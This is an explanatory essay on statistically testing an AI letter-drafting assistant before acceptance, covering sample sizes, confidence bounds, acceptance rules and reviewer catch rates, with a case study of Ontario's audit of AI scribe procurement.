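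Sometimes experts disagree because the rules allow more than one answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 AI graders mark the same answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings. According to Nagl, 22 of the AI graders graded at or near the majority's reading, and none adopted the minority's. An office that chose a grader because it agreed with most of its experts would adopt the majority's reading, perhaps without noticing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that how researchers handle items with several defensible ratings can change which AI grader they select and what they conclude about the system being tested.

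Before marking starts, the office's lawyers can settle the ambiguities they know about. If a new one comes up, the adjudicator should record the draft as disputed instead of marking it right or wrong. If a random sample of 400 drafts has 10 that are clearly wrong and 6 that are disputed, the office can report an error rate between 2.5% and 4.0%, depending on the reading. If some caseworkers currently follow one reading and some the other, rejecting the assistant for choosing one would be unfair, but the office would still need a ruling, because claimants in the same position are getting different answers.

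## How many cases are needed, and how sure the result is

When the markers finish, the benefits office knows how many of the sampled drafts were wrong. The error rate across all its mail may be higher or lower than in the sample, because chance determined which letters were picked. The office can use statistical methods to estimate a plausible upper limit for that rate, and to work out in advance how many letters to test.

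### A test with no failures

Suppose the markers check the drafts for 59 randomly drawn letters and find nothing wrong. If the assistant's true error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ correct drafts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. An assistant that gets 10% of letters wrong would produce 59 correct drafts in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so the office can almost rule out that rate. One that gets 1% wrong would do so 55% of the time, so a 1% error rate is still quite possible.

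The 95% upper confidence bound is the error rate at which a result this good would have had a chance of exactly 5%. With no failures, that means

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 59 letters, the bound is 4.95%. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, which gives the approximation

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting more than 30 operations without complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 60 patients can rule out a death rate above about 5%, but not a rate of 3%.

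The 95% means that if the office ran many such tests, the bound would be at or above the true error rate in at least 95% of them. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant's error rate is below the bound. That chance would also depend on how likely the various error rates were before the test.

### What each failure adds

If the test does turn up failures, the office needs a larger sample to support the same claim. The exact binomial method, also called the Clopper–Pearson method, extends the calculation to $k$ failures. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance of $k$ or fewer failures is 5%:

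$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

The table gives the number of cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below a target.

| Target error rate | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

An office that planned for 59 letters and found one wrong draft can't claim an error rate below 5%. Fewer cases are needed if the office accepts less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing systems that learn by trial and error, calculates that 90% confidence in a rate below 5% takes 45 clean trials, or 77 with one failure. The figure of 2,995 also appears in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which warns that it is an illustration and not a recommended sample size for every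 purpose.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula. They calculate the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed error rate, and take about two standard errors on either side of $\hat p$ as the 95% margin. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this when there are many questions. But if there are no failures, $\hat p$ and the margin are both zero, so after 59 correct drafts the formula gives an error rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that such methods usually make the uncertainty look much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred cases.

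When errors are rare, even 300 cases may not be enough for the simple formula, because only a handful of them are failures. With 5 failures in 300 cases, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.9% on the failure rate, while the exact method gives 3.5%.

In the previous section's sample of 400 drafts, 10 were clearly wrong and 6 were disputed. The exact upper bound on the error rate is 4.2% if the disputed drafts count as right and about 6.0% if they count as wrong. These calculations assume a simple random sample and reliable marking. If the office has weighted its strata or corrected for an AI grader's mistakes, it needs a formula that accounts for this.

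The office may want to estimate the error rate, not just show that it is below some limit. To estimate a rate of about 2.9% to within one percentage point either way, it would need about 1,080 letters. To estimate it to within half a point, it would need about 4,300, because halving the margin takes four times as many cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which plans tests of AI systems for a defined range of conditions, warns that collecting enough cases with known answers usually takes a lot of time.

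### Accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one

Any test on a sample can accept a system that is too inaccurate or reject one that is good enough. Manufacturers have long faced the same problem when they inspect part of a delivery. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, from the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the chance of accepting a delivery of unacceptable quality the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting one of acceptable quality the producer's risk. The simplest sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size $n$ and the largest number of failures $c$ that the buyer will accept.

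A plan that allows no failures keeps the consumer's risk low but can make the producer's risk very high. Suppose the office tests 299 letters and accepts the assistant only if every draft is correct. An assistant with an error rate of 1% would pass 5% of the time, as intended. But one with an error rate of 0.5%, half of what the office allows, would pass only 22% of the time.

In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for US military testers, Truett (2013) criticises test plans that consider only one of the risks. If the requirement is a 90% success rate and testers allow one failure in 50 runs, a system that succeeds 95% of the time will pass the test only 28% of the time. Truett advises testers to choose a level of performance that they want to pass and one that they want to fail, then decide how much risk to accept at each.

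Suppose the benefits office plans to test 300 randomly drawn letters and accept the assistant if five or fewer drafts are wrong. The chance of acceptance depends on the assistant's true error rate.

| True error rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | More than 99% |
| 2% | 44% | 83% |
| 2.9% | 13% | 34% |
| 4% | 2% | 5% |

A graph of the first two columns is the plan's operating characteristic curve. If the office considers 1% good enough and 2.9% too high, it runs an 8% risk of rejecting an assistant at 1% and a 13% risk of accepting one at 2.9%. An assistant at 2% is about as likely to be accepted as rejected.

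Changing only the number of allowed failures would reduce one risk and increase the other. To reduce both, the office has to test more letters. With 540 letters and up to nine failures allowed, both risks would be about 5%.

Testers also need a larger sample when the two levels of performance are closer together. In Truett's examples, they need 86 runs to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one with each risk at about 10%, and 288 runs to distinguish 90% from 85%.

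### Testing until the system passes

The last column of the table shows what happens if the office gives the vendor three tries, each on 300 fresh letters, and accepts the assistant as soon as it passes. For an assistant with a 2.9% error rate, the chance of passing is

$$1-(1-0.131)^3 \approx 0.34.$$

The assistant does not improve between tries, but allowing three tries instead of one raises its chance of acceptance from 13% to about one in three. Readers can't tell from a report on the successful test alone whether earlier attempts failed.

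The office should therefore combine all the results for an unchanged assistant. If 12 of 300 drafts are wrong in the first test and 5 of 300 in the second, the observed error rate is 17 in 600, or 2.8%, with an upper bound of 4.2%. The second test alone would give a rate of 1.7% and an upper bound of 3.5%.

If the vendor has changed the assistant after a failure, the earlier results belong to a different system, and the office can reasonably run a new test on fresh letters. But some changes make no difference, and then the new test only gives the assistant another chance to pass by luck. The office should record every attempt and decide in advance how many to allow.

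A planned second sample doesn't cause this problem. In the double sampling plans that NIST describes, the buyer can accept, reject or take another sample after seeing the first result. If there is a second sample, the buyer decides on the combined results, using limits chosen in advance to control both risks. Sequential plans allow a decision after each case. An office that stops an ordinary test when the figures look good has no such limits to control the risks.

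The same difficulty arises with several vendors. If five vendors each offer an assistant with a 2.9% error rate, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will pass the 300-letter test.

It also arises when the office sets several limits, such as one for wrong entitlements and one for missing duties. If it wants both upper bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, it can allow each a 2.5% chance of being too low. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests this approach, the Bonferroni method, among others. The number of clean cases needed to show a rate below 1% then rises from 299 to 368.

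### Repeated runs and related cases

Because the assistant's drafts vary, the office might run each letter several times. How much this improves the estimate of the error rate depends on how the mistakes are spread across letters. If the assistant always fails on the same 2.9% of letters, five runs per letter are no more informative than one, but if it has a 2.9% chance of failing on every letter, a repeat is as informative as a new letter.

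Let $p_i$ be the chance that the assistant gets letter $i$ wrong. In terms of error rates, Miller's formula for the variance of the estimate with $n$ letters and $K$ runs per letter is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat e) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right).$$

$\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ measures how much the letters differ in difficulty, and more runs can't reduce it. The other term comes from the average variation between runs on the same letter, and it shrinks as $K$ grows.

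Suppose the assistant fails half the time on 5.8% of letters and never on the rest, for an overall error rate of 2.9%. Running 300 letters five times each would give about the same precision as running 510 letters once. The markers would have to read 1,500 drafts instead of 510, so when marking is most of the work, adding new letters is better than repeating runs. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency (pass^k).

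Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature just to reduce the variation between runs. Doing so changes the system being tested, and it can turn an occasional error on a letter into one that happens on every run.

Related cases also give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this with results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was about three times the usual figure. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. For another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only 10%, so the number of questions per passage isn't enough to tell how much the questions overlap.

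A common approximation for groups of equal size is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of cases in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. If the office picked 60 claimants at random, tested five letters from each and found a correlation of 0.5, its 300 letters would be worth about 100. Drawing 300 letters separately from the whole mail avoids most of this loss.

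It is safest to count only independently drawn units as cases. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on laser sensors for cars, applies the rule of three to independent units, each of which may be a whole recorded sequence rather than a single frame. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, the true margin of error is twice the reported one.

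### Comparing two systems on the same cases

An office choosing between two assistants should test both on the same letters, so that neither gets an easier set. Suppose the markers get these results for 300 letters.

| | Assistant B right | Assistant B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A right | 280 | 12 |
| Assistant A wrong | 3 | 5 |

Assistant A got 8 letters wrong (2.7%) and assistant B got 17 wrong (5.7%), a difference of 3.0 percentage points. If these results had come from two separate samples, the 95% margin of error would have been 3.2 points, so the difference could have been due to chance. The paired calculation is

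$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right)},$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of letters that only one assistant got wrong, here 12 and 3. It gives a margin of 2.5 points, which rules out zero.

With so few disagreements, an exact test is safer. The 285 letters on which both assistants were right or both were wrong don't show which is more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, each of the remaining 15 letters would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is reasonably good evidence that A is better, but it doesn't show that A is good enough, since the upper bound on its error rate is still 4.8%.

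The office can compare the assistant with its current staff in the same way. Caseworkers answer the sampled letters, and the markers judge both sets of replies without knowing who wrote them. If the office plans to have caseworkers review the assistant's drafts, it should compare the reviewed drafts with replies that staff write unaided. For each letter, one caseworker should review the draft and another should write the unaided reply, because a letter is easier to answer the second time.

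Suppose staff and the assistant handle the same 300 letters. Staff get 12 wrong and the assistant gets 8 wrong, including 2 that staff also get wrong. That leaves 10 letters that only staff get wrong and 6 that only the assistant gets wrong. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about 45% of the time, so the office can't conclude that the assistant is better.

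The office can't conclude that the assistant and the staff are equally accurate either, because a small test often finds no significant difference even between systems that differ a lot. It should instead decide beforehand how much worse than staff the assistant could be and still be acceptable. In this example, the office could say with 95% confidence that the assistant's error rate is at most about 0.9 points higher than the staff's, so the assistant would pass if the limit were one point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes such limits in advance. It checks its method by comparing two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find.

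### Current guidance

NIST's *New Report* introduces *NIST AI 800-3*, a February 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running every question many times can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly but leaves generalized accuracy uncertain, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. The office needs to know the generalized accuracy for the population of mail it handles.

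NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. In results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages did. They depend on more assumptions, some of which can be checked against the data. For one assistant and a few hundred letters, the exact binomial method is enough for the office.

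Two other NIST documents have a wider scope. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on *NIST AI 800-2*, a draft guide to testing language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argued that accuracy alone is not enough and drew on research into how reliably agents perform. In August, NIST (2026) introduced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that organisations can adapt to assess the effects of their own AI systems.

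### Failures too rare to measure

Some mistakes are so serious that even a very low rate is too high. Suppose the office wants to show that the assistant reveals another claimant's medical details in fewer than one letter in 100,000. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 300,000 letters, or thirty months of mail, and find no such mistake.

A clean result is also less informative when failures are rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts. A clean result on that test is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it would hardly help anyone decide between the two lower rates.

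Software that controls aircraft is an extreme case of this problem. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

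Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system handles one input a month in real use and testers can run one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A drafting assistant is a little like this, because it could answer years of letters in a few days. But Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than running the program.

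Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier knowledge of its reliability, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the program will run for another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires having already observed a billion. Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid the problem, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In one large dataset that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

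Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. They add that doubts about the test itself then matter more, including whether its answer key can be trusted. If the office's markers notice only half of the wrong drafts, a clean result on 299 letters shows an error rate below about 2%, not 1%. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because the evidence testers can collect depends on the system.

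For very rare failures, then, the office needs grounds for confidence besides the test, such as the system's design. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety-critical functions in simple, separate parts, which are easier to analyse. The office could add a small conventional program that stops any letter containing a name or reference number from another claimant's file, and its staff could inspect that program line by line. The program could still miss other leaks, such as a description of someone's illness without a name or reference number.

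For conventional software, proofs can reduce the amount of testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers 99% of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, testing the other 1% takes about 30 million. But a proof applies only to formal descriptions of the program and its surroundings, and either may be wrong.

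The office could also restrict what the assistant does, by keeping letters about stopping a payment away from it or by giving it access only to the file of the claimant who wrote. British nuclear guidelines took a similar approach when Littlewood and Strigini wrote their first paper. Designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater safety had to have separate protection.

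Finally, people can check the output, but the office shouldn't simply multiply the system's failure rate by the checkers', because both may fail on the same cases. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million inputs, different versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are harder for everyone.

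The same can happen with an assistant and a caseworker. Suppose each misses a vital fact in 1% of letters. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it in one letter in 10,000. But if all their mistakes were in the tenth of letters that are complex, where each misses the fact 10% of the time, both would miss it in one letter in 1,000.

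## Setting the rule for accepting or rejecting

In the benefits office's test of 200 routine and 200 complex letters, the assistant got 1% of the routine drafts and 20% of the complex ones wrong, which comes to 2.9% overall when weighted by the office's actual mix of mail. To decide whether to buy the assistant, the office needs more than that figure. It also needs an acceptance rule, set before the test, that defines which results will lead it to accept or reject the system.

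### What an error rate leaves out

Some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose the office decides that a serious error, such as a wrong entitlement, is as bad as 100 minor ones. Two assistants each get 2.9% of letters wrong. The first makes minor errors in 2.4% of letters and serious ones in 0.5%, and the second makes minor errors in 0.9% and serious ones in 2.0%. Over 10,000 letters, the first does damage equal to 5,240 minor errors and the second to 20,090, nearly four times as much. The figure of 100 is a disputable judgement, but an office that ignores severity is in effect counting a serious error as no worse than a minor one, which is much harder to defend.

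The office also needs to know its current error rate. Suppose its caseworkers, working without the assistant, get 3% of routine letters and 8% of complex ones wrong, or 3.5% overall. The assistant's drafts would then be slightly more accurate on average, even before anyone checked them. If the caseworkers got only 1% wrong overall, using the drafts unchecked would nearly triple the number of errors.

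The acceptable error rate for drafts depends on how many errors caseworkers catch before the letters are sent. If the office can tolerate errors in 1.5% of the letters it sends, and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors in drafts, up to 3.75% of drafts can be wrong. If they catch only 30%, the limit is about 2.1%. An assistant with a 2.9% error rate would be acceptable in the first case but not in the second.

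### How Ontario approved 20 AI scribes

Ontario's Ministry of Health started and partly funded a programme to give doctors and other health professionals access to AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, drew up a list of approved vendors. It designed the bidding process in consultation with the ministry and two other health bodies, Ontario Health and OntarioMD.

In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored each bid out of 530. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario published the breakdown in May 2026.

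| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

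A vendor needed 371 points to pass, and no criterion in this stage had a minimum, so it could lose up to 159 points on any of them. Accuracy was worth only 20 points. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still reach 407. The average approved vendor earned 12 points for accuracy and would have passed without them. A vendor with no presence in Ontario, however, needed full marks on everything else to pass.

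The accuracy points came from two recordings of simulated consultations, the same for every vendor. Vendors ran the recordings through their systems without the evaluators watching and submitted the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed the notes.

Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy, or a statement that the doctor had found no masses when nobody had discussed any. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. All 20 had at least one kind of error. The evaluators had commented on these errors, but the vendors still passed under the scoring rule.

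In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, two family doctors who study health technology recall that physicians were assured that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage". A doctor who read that could reasonably have assumed that a scribe had to write accurate notes to be approved, and so taken approval as evidence of accuracy.

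### What two recordings can show

Suppose that a vendor had produced two faultless notes. By the method in the previous section, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/2} \approx 0.78,$$

so an error rate as high as 78% would still be possible. A scribe that gets half of its notes wrong would produce two correct ones a quarter of the time. Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the two recordings as a random sample of real consultations.

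With one correct note and one wrong one, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 1% to 99%, so two recordings are almost useless for ranking vendors on it.

In the audit, systems from 60% of the vendors recorded the wrong drug, but this doesn't mean that scribes get the drug wrong in 60% of consultations. Every vendor used the same recordings, so a single indistinct drug name could have caused many of the errors.

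The failures were still a good reason to act. If Supply Ontario had rejected any system that recorded the wrong drug in either note, 12 of the 20 approved vendors would have failed. A scribe that makes this mistake in 2% of consultations would pass such a test 96% of the time, so the test would rarely have rejected a good product unless the recordings were unusually difficult. Supply Ontario could have checked their difficulty by asking a few doctors to write notes from them. It would have needed a much larger test to show that the eight remaining vendors' notes were accurate.

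### The replies to the audit

Critics of the audit say its tests were out of date. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, told Glauser that they took place in 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk adds that the audit examined a past procurement, not current use. But C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting where the auditor general presented her findings, applies those findings to tools in use through summer 2025.

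Whichever of the two dates is used, the audit's figures are a poor guide to the scribes doctors use now. But newer scribes may still not be accurate enough. The 2026 audit of three commercial products described earlier found a verified failure in about a third of notes. The scoring rule is also flawed regardless of when the tests were run, because it would let an inaccurate product through.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said the errors arose while officials were reviewing the scribes and were "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to a Canadian Press story carried by CJME. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, replied that her doctor had recently used a scribe during her appointment. Crawford is right that the errors in the test notes didn't affect real patients, but such tests are meant to find errors before patients are affected, and Ontario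 approved the products that made these errors.

The most important reply is that doctors check the notes. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) reports that Crawford stressed that doctors make the final decisions. Falk said that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". This defence depends on the share of errors doctors catch, and none of the replies includes a figure for it. In the study of AI-drafted messages mentioned earlier, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

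OntarioMD told doctors in its guidelines to review the notes, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommended making confirmation compulsory, and Supply Ontario agreed to study whether that was feasible. A confirmation button shows who is responsible and may prompt some doctors to look again. But a doctor can click it without reading the note, so the clicks don't show how many errors review removes.

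Officials also said that they had received no reports of patient harm, with about 5,000 physicians using scribes, according to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a page by the malpractice firm Gluckstein Lawyers, and Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). This is some evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but a report requires somebody to notice the harm and trace it to the note. Suppose each physician has produced 1,000 notes, one note in 100,000 has harmed a patient, and one such harm in 100 reaches officials. Fifty patients would have been harmed, but there would still be a 61% chance that officials had received no reports.

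Falk also warned that without formal approval, doctors might go back to consumer tools that nobody oversees. This is a good argument for having an approved list, but a weaker one for this particular list, because doctors would still have had eight products to choose from if the wrong-drug test had been the only extra requirement.

The test also didn't compare the scribes' notes with notes that doctors write unaided, which contain errors and omissions too. Ontario therefore couldn't tell whether a scribe would make medical records better or worse.

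### Live demonstrations as a remedy

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommended live demonstrations, which would make it harder for vendors to submit the best of several notes or edit a note before submitting it. All 20 vendors in Ontario submitted notes with errors, so any vendors that did this still left errors in. Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation but promised only to "consider" such demonstrations.

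A live demonstration improves the evidence from each recording but doesn't add recordings. Even if a product wrote two correct notes in front of the evaluators, its error rate could still be as high as 78%. Supply Ontario would have learned far more from a few hundred varied consultations, processed under supervision and marked by people who didn't know which product had written each note.

Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organisation, has since run a scribe programme for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians. An external advisory group set the requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, an independent evaluation found that about 90% of clinicians considered the tool valuable to their practice and about 80% reported a significant reduction in mental load. These results are useful, but they are clinicians' opinions,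 and the institute's summary gives no error rate for the notes.

### Minimums for essential requirements

Supply Ontario used a compensatory rule, under which good results on one criterion make up for bad results on another. This is reasonable for preferences, since a buyer might accept a clumsier interface in return for better training, but not for essential requirements. For example, a vendor's office in Ontario does not make up for a wrong drug in a patient's record.

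The alternative is a conjunctive rule, which requires a system to meet every limit separately. If $L_j$ is the highest acceptable error rate for requirement $j$ and $U_j$ is the upper confidence bound from the test, the buyer accepts only if

$$U_j \le L_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The buyer can then use points for price and convenience to choose among the systems that pass.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommended a higher weight and a minimum score for criteria such as accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weights, saying that its mandatory and technical criteria together gave these matters enough weight. It accepted minimum scores but cited only security and privacy as reasons for them.

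Setting a minimum score for accuracy matters more than how heavily accuracy is weighted. Supply Ontario would have had to make accuracy worth more than 159 of the 530 points to exclude a vendor that scored zero on it through weight alone. A minimum of 15 out of 20 would have excluded that vendor without changing any weights, and would also have excluded a vendor with the average accuracy score of 12.

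Each extra minimum makes the benefits office more likely to reject a good system. If a system has a 90% chance of meeting each of five minimums, and the results are independent, it will meet all five only 59% of the time. The office should therefore set a minimum only where missing it would be reason enough to reject the system. Serious errors need their own limit, because otherwise correctly spelled names could offset wrong entitlements in the overall score.

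Each important kind of case also needs its own limit, because an average over all cases is a compensatory rule too. In the benefits office, good results on nine routine letters would offset bad results on one complex letter.

The same thing can happen with groups of people. Ontario's audit also examined a service that will verify citizens' identities by facial recognition. A 2022 vendor report described its own test group of 214 people as too small and not diverse enough. A 2023 test of whether the service could detect impostors, such as people holding up a photograph, covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. If the system had made no errors on 214 randomly chosen people, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.4%. For a group making up a tenth of them, about 21 people, the bound would be 13%. The ministry says it has since added testing with diverse users and kept other ways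 to get services, such as going in person.

### Writing the limits before the test

If the office chooses its limits after seeing the results, it can make almost any system pass. A manager who wants the assistant might see the 2.9% and decide that 3% is a reasonable limit. The office calculated the risks of accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one when it planned its sample, and those calculations hold only if the limits stay fixed.

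The office also has to check that a good system could pass. Suppose it wants to show that fewer than 1% of routine letters contain a serious error, and tests 200 of them. Even with no serious errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5%, so no assistant could pass. With 628 letters, the office could allow up to two serious errors, and an assistant with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 87% of the time.

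People who gain from a purchase shouldn't run the test or mark the outputs. In Ontario, much of the evidence about privacy and security came from the vendors. The Healthy Debate article calls independent verification the audit's most important recommendation. *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* (Vescera, 2026) reports that one approved vendor's website carried testimonials from doctors who may not exist. This is a good reason to check what a vendor says about itself, though it doesn't show that the vendor's scribe was inaccurate.

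The independent tester can be an outside company or a group of experienced caseworkers from another department who mark the benefits office's letters, as long as the caseworkers don't report to the manager who wants the assistant. The tester should send the full results directly to the person who makes the decision, so that nobody can leave out unfavorable ones.

### Accepting the system for part of the work

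The office can accept the assistant for some letters and reject it for others. With the error rates from the earlier examples, it has three main options. The counts below are the number of wrong letters out of 10,000 a month, before anyone reviews the assistant's drafts.

| Who writes the letters | Wrong routine letters | Wrong complex letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers write all of them | 270 | 80 | 350 |
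| The assistant drafts all of them | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| The assistant drafts routine letters and caseworkers write complex ones | 90 | 80 | 170 |

If the office looked only at the averages, it might use the assistant for everything, which would cut errors by 60 a month but give claimants with complex letters two and a half times as many wrong answers as before. Dividing the work would cut errors by 180 a month and make neither group worse off.

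If caseworkers reviewed the complex drafts and caught 60% of the errors, 8% of the letters would still be wrong, the same rate as when caseworkers write them themselves. Using the drafts would make complex letters more accurate only if caseworkers caught more than 60% of the errors.

This solution depends on sorting the letters correctly. The office should therefore measure the 1% error rate on letters that clerks labelled routine on arrival, so that the figure includes any complex letters they mislabelled. It should also block the assistant from opening files labelled complex, because busy staff will be tempted to try it on them. The block is conventional software, so the office can check it with a few scripted tests.

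Deciding after a test to accept the assistant only for the kinds of letter it handled well can be misleading. Suppose the office tests the assistant on 40 letters of each of ten kinds, and the true error rate is 5% for every kind. There is about a 75% chance that at least one kind will show no errors, and accepting the assistant for that kind would be relying on luck. The office can avoid this by choosing a few kinds before the test, or by retesting the kinds it wants to accept on fresh letters.

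The difference between error rates of 1% and 20% is much too large to be luck, but with 2 errors in 200 routine letters, the true error rate for routine letters could still be as high as 3.1%. The office could treat this first test as a pilot, give up on complex letters for now, and write a rule for a second test on 628 new routine letters.

| What the markers look for | Limit on the error rate | Failures allowed in 628 letters |
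|---|---|---|
| A serious error in the letter as the caseworker would send it | Below 1% | 2 |
| Any error in the assistant's draft | Below 3% | 11 |
| Another claimant's details in the draft | No case in the test | 0 |

The first two limits each apply with 95% confidence. For the third, even a test with no disclosures would leave disclosure rates of up to about 0.5% possible, which is far too high for medical details. Failing that test would be enough to reject the system, but accepting it would also depend on the separate blocking program described in the previous section.

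### Testing the reviewer with the system

The first limit in the table applies to reviewed letters, because claimants receive the caseworker's final version. The office can collect these from the ordinary queue, as in the earlier own-case test.

The office still needs a limit on errors in the drafts. If it looked only at final letters, it might accept a poor assistant because caseworkers checked the drafts unusually carefully that month. Their attention may fade once the novelty wears off, and an accurate assistant would then do less damage than a poor one.

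It's also useful to know what share of errors caseworkers catch, but an ordinary test won't measure this precisely because it will include too few errors. If 1% of routine drafts are wrong, 628 letters will contain only about six wrong drafts. The office could add 50 drafts with planted errors. If caseworkers caught 30 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. Review would then reduce the 1% error rate to between 0.3% and 0.5%, if the assistant's own errors were no harder to spot than the planted ones.

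The test should also record how long the review takes. Crawford said that scribes save doctors around five hours a week, but such a figure supports a purchase only if it includes the time for a careful check. If a caseworker needed ten minutes to write a routine reply and nine to check a draft against the case file and the regulations, the assistant would save one minute per letter. If the office had promised its managers a saving of five minutes per letter, caseworkers could achieve it only by checking less.

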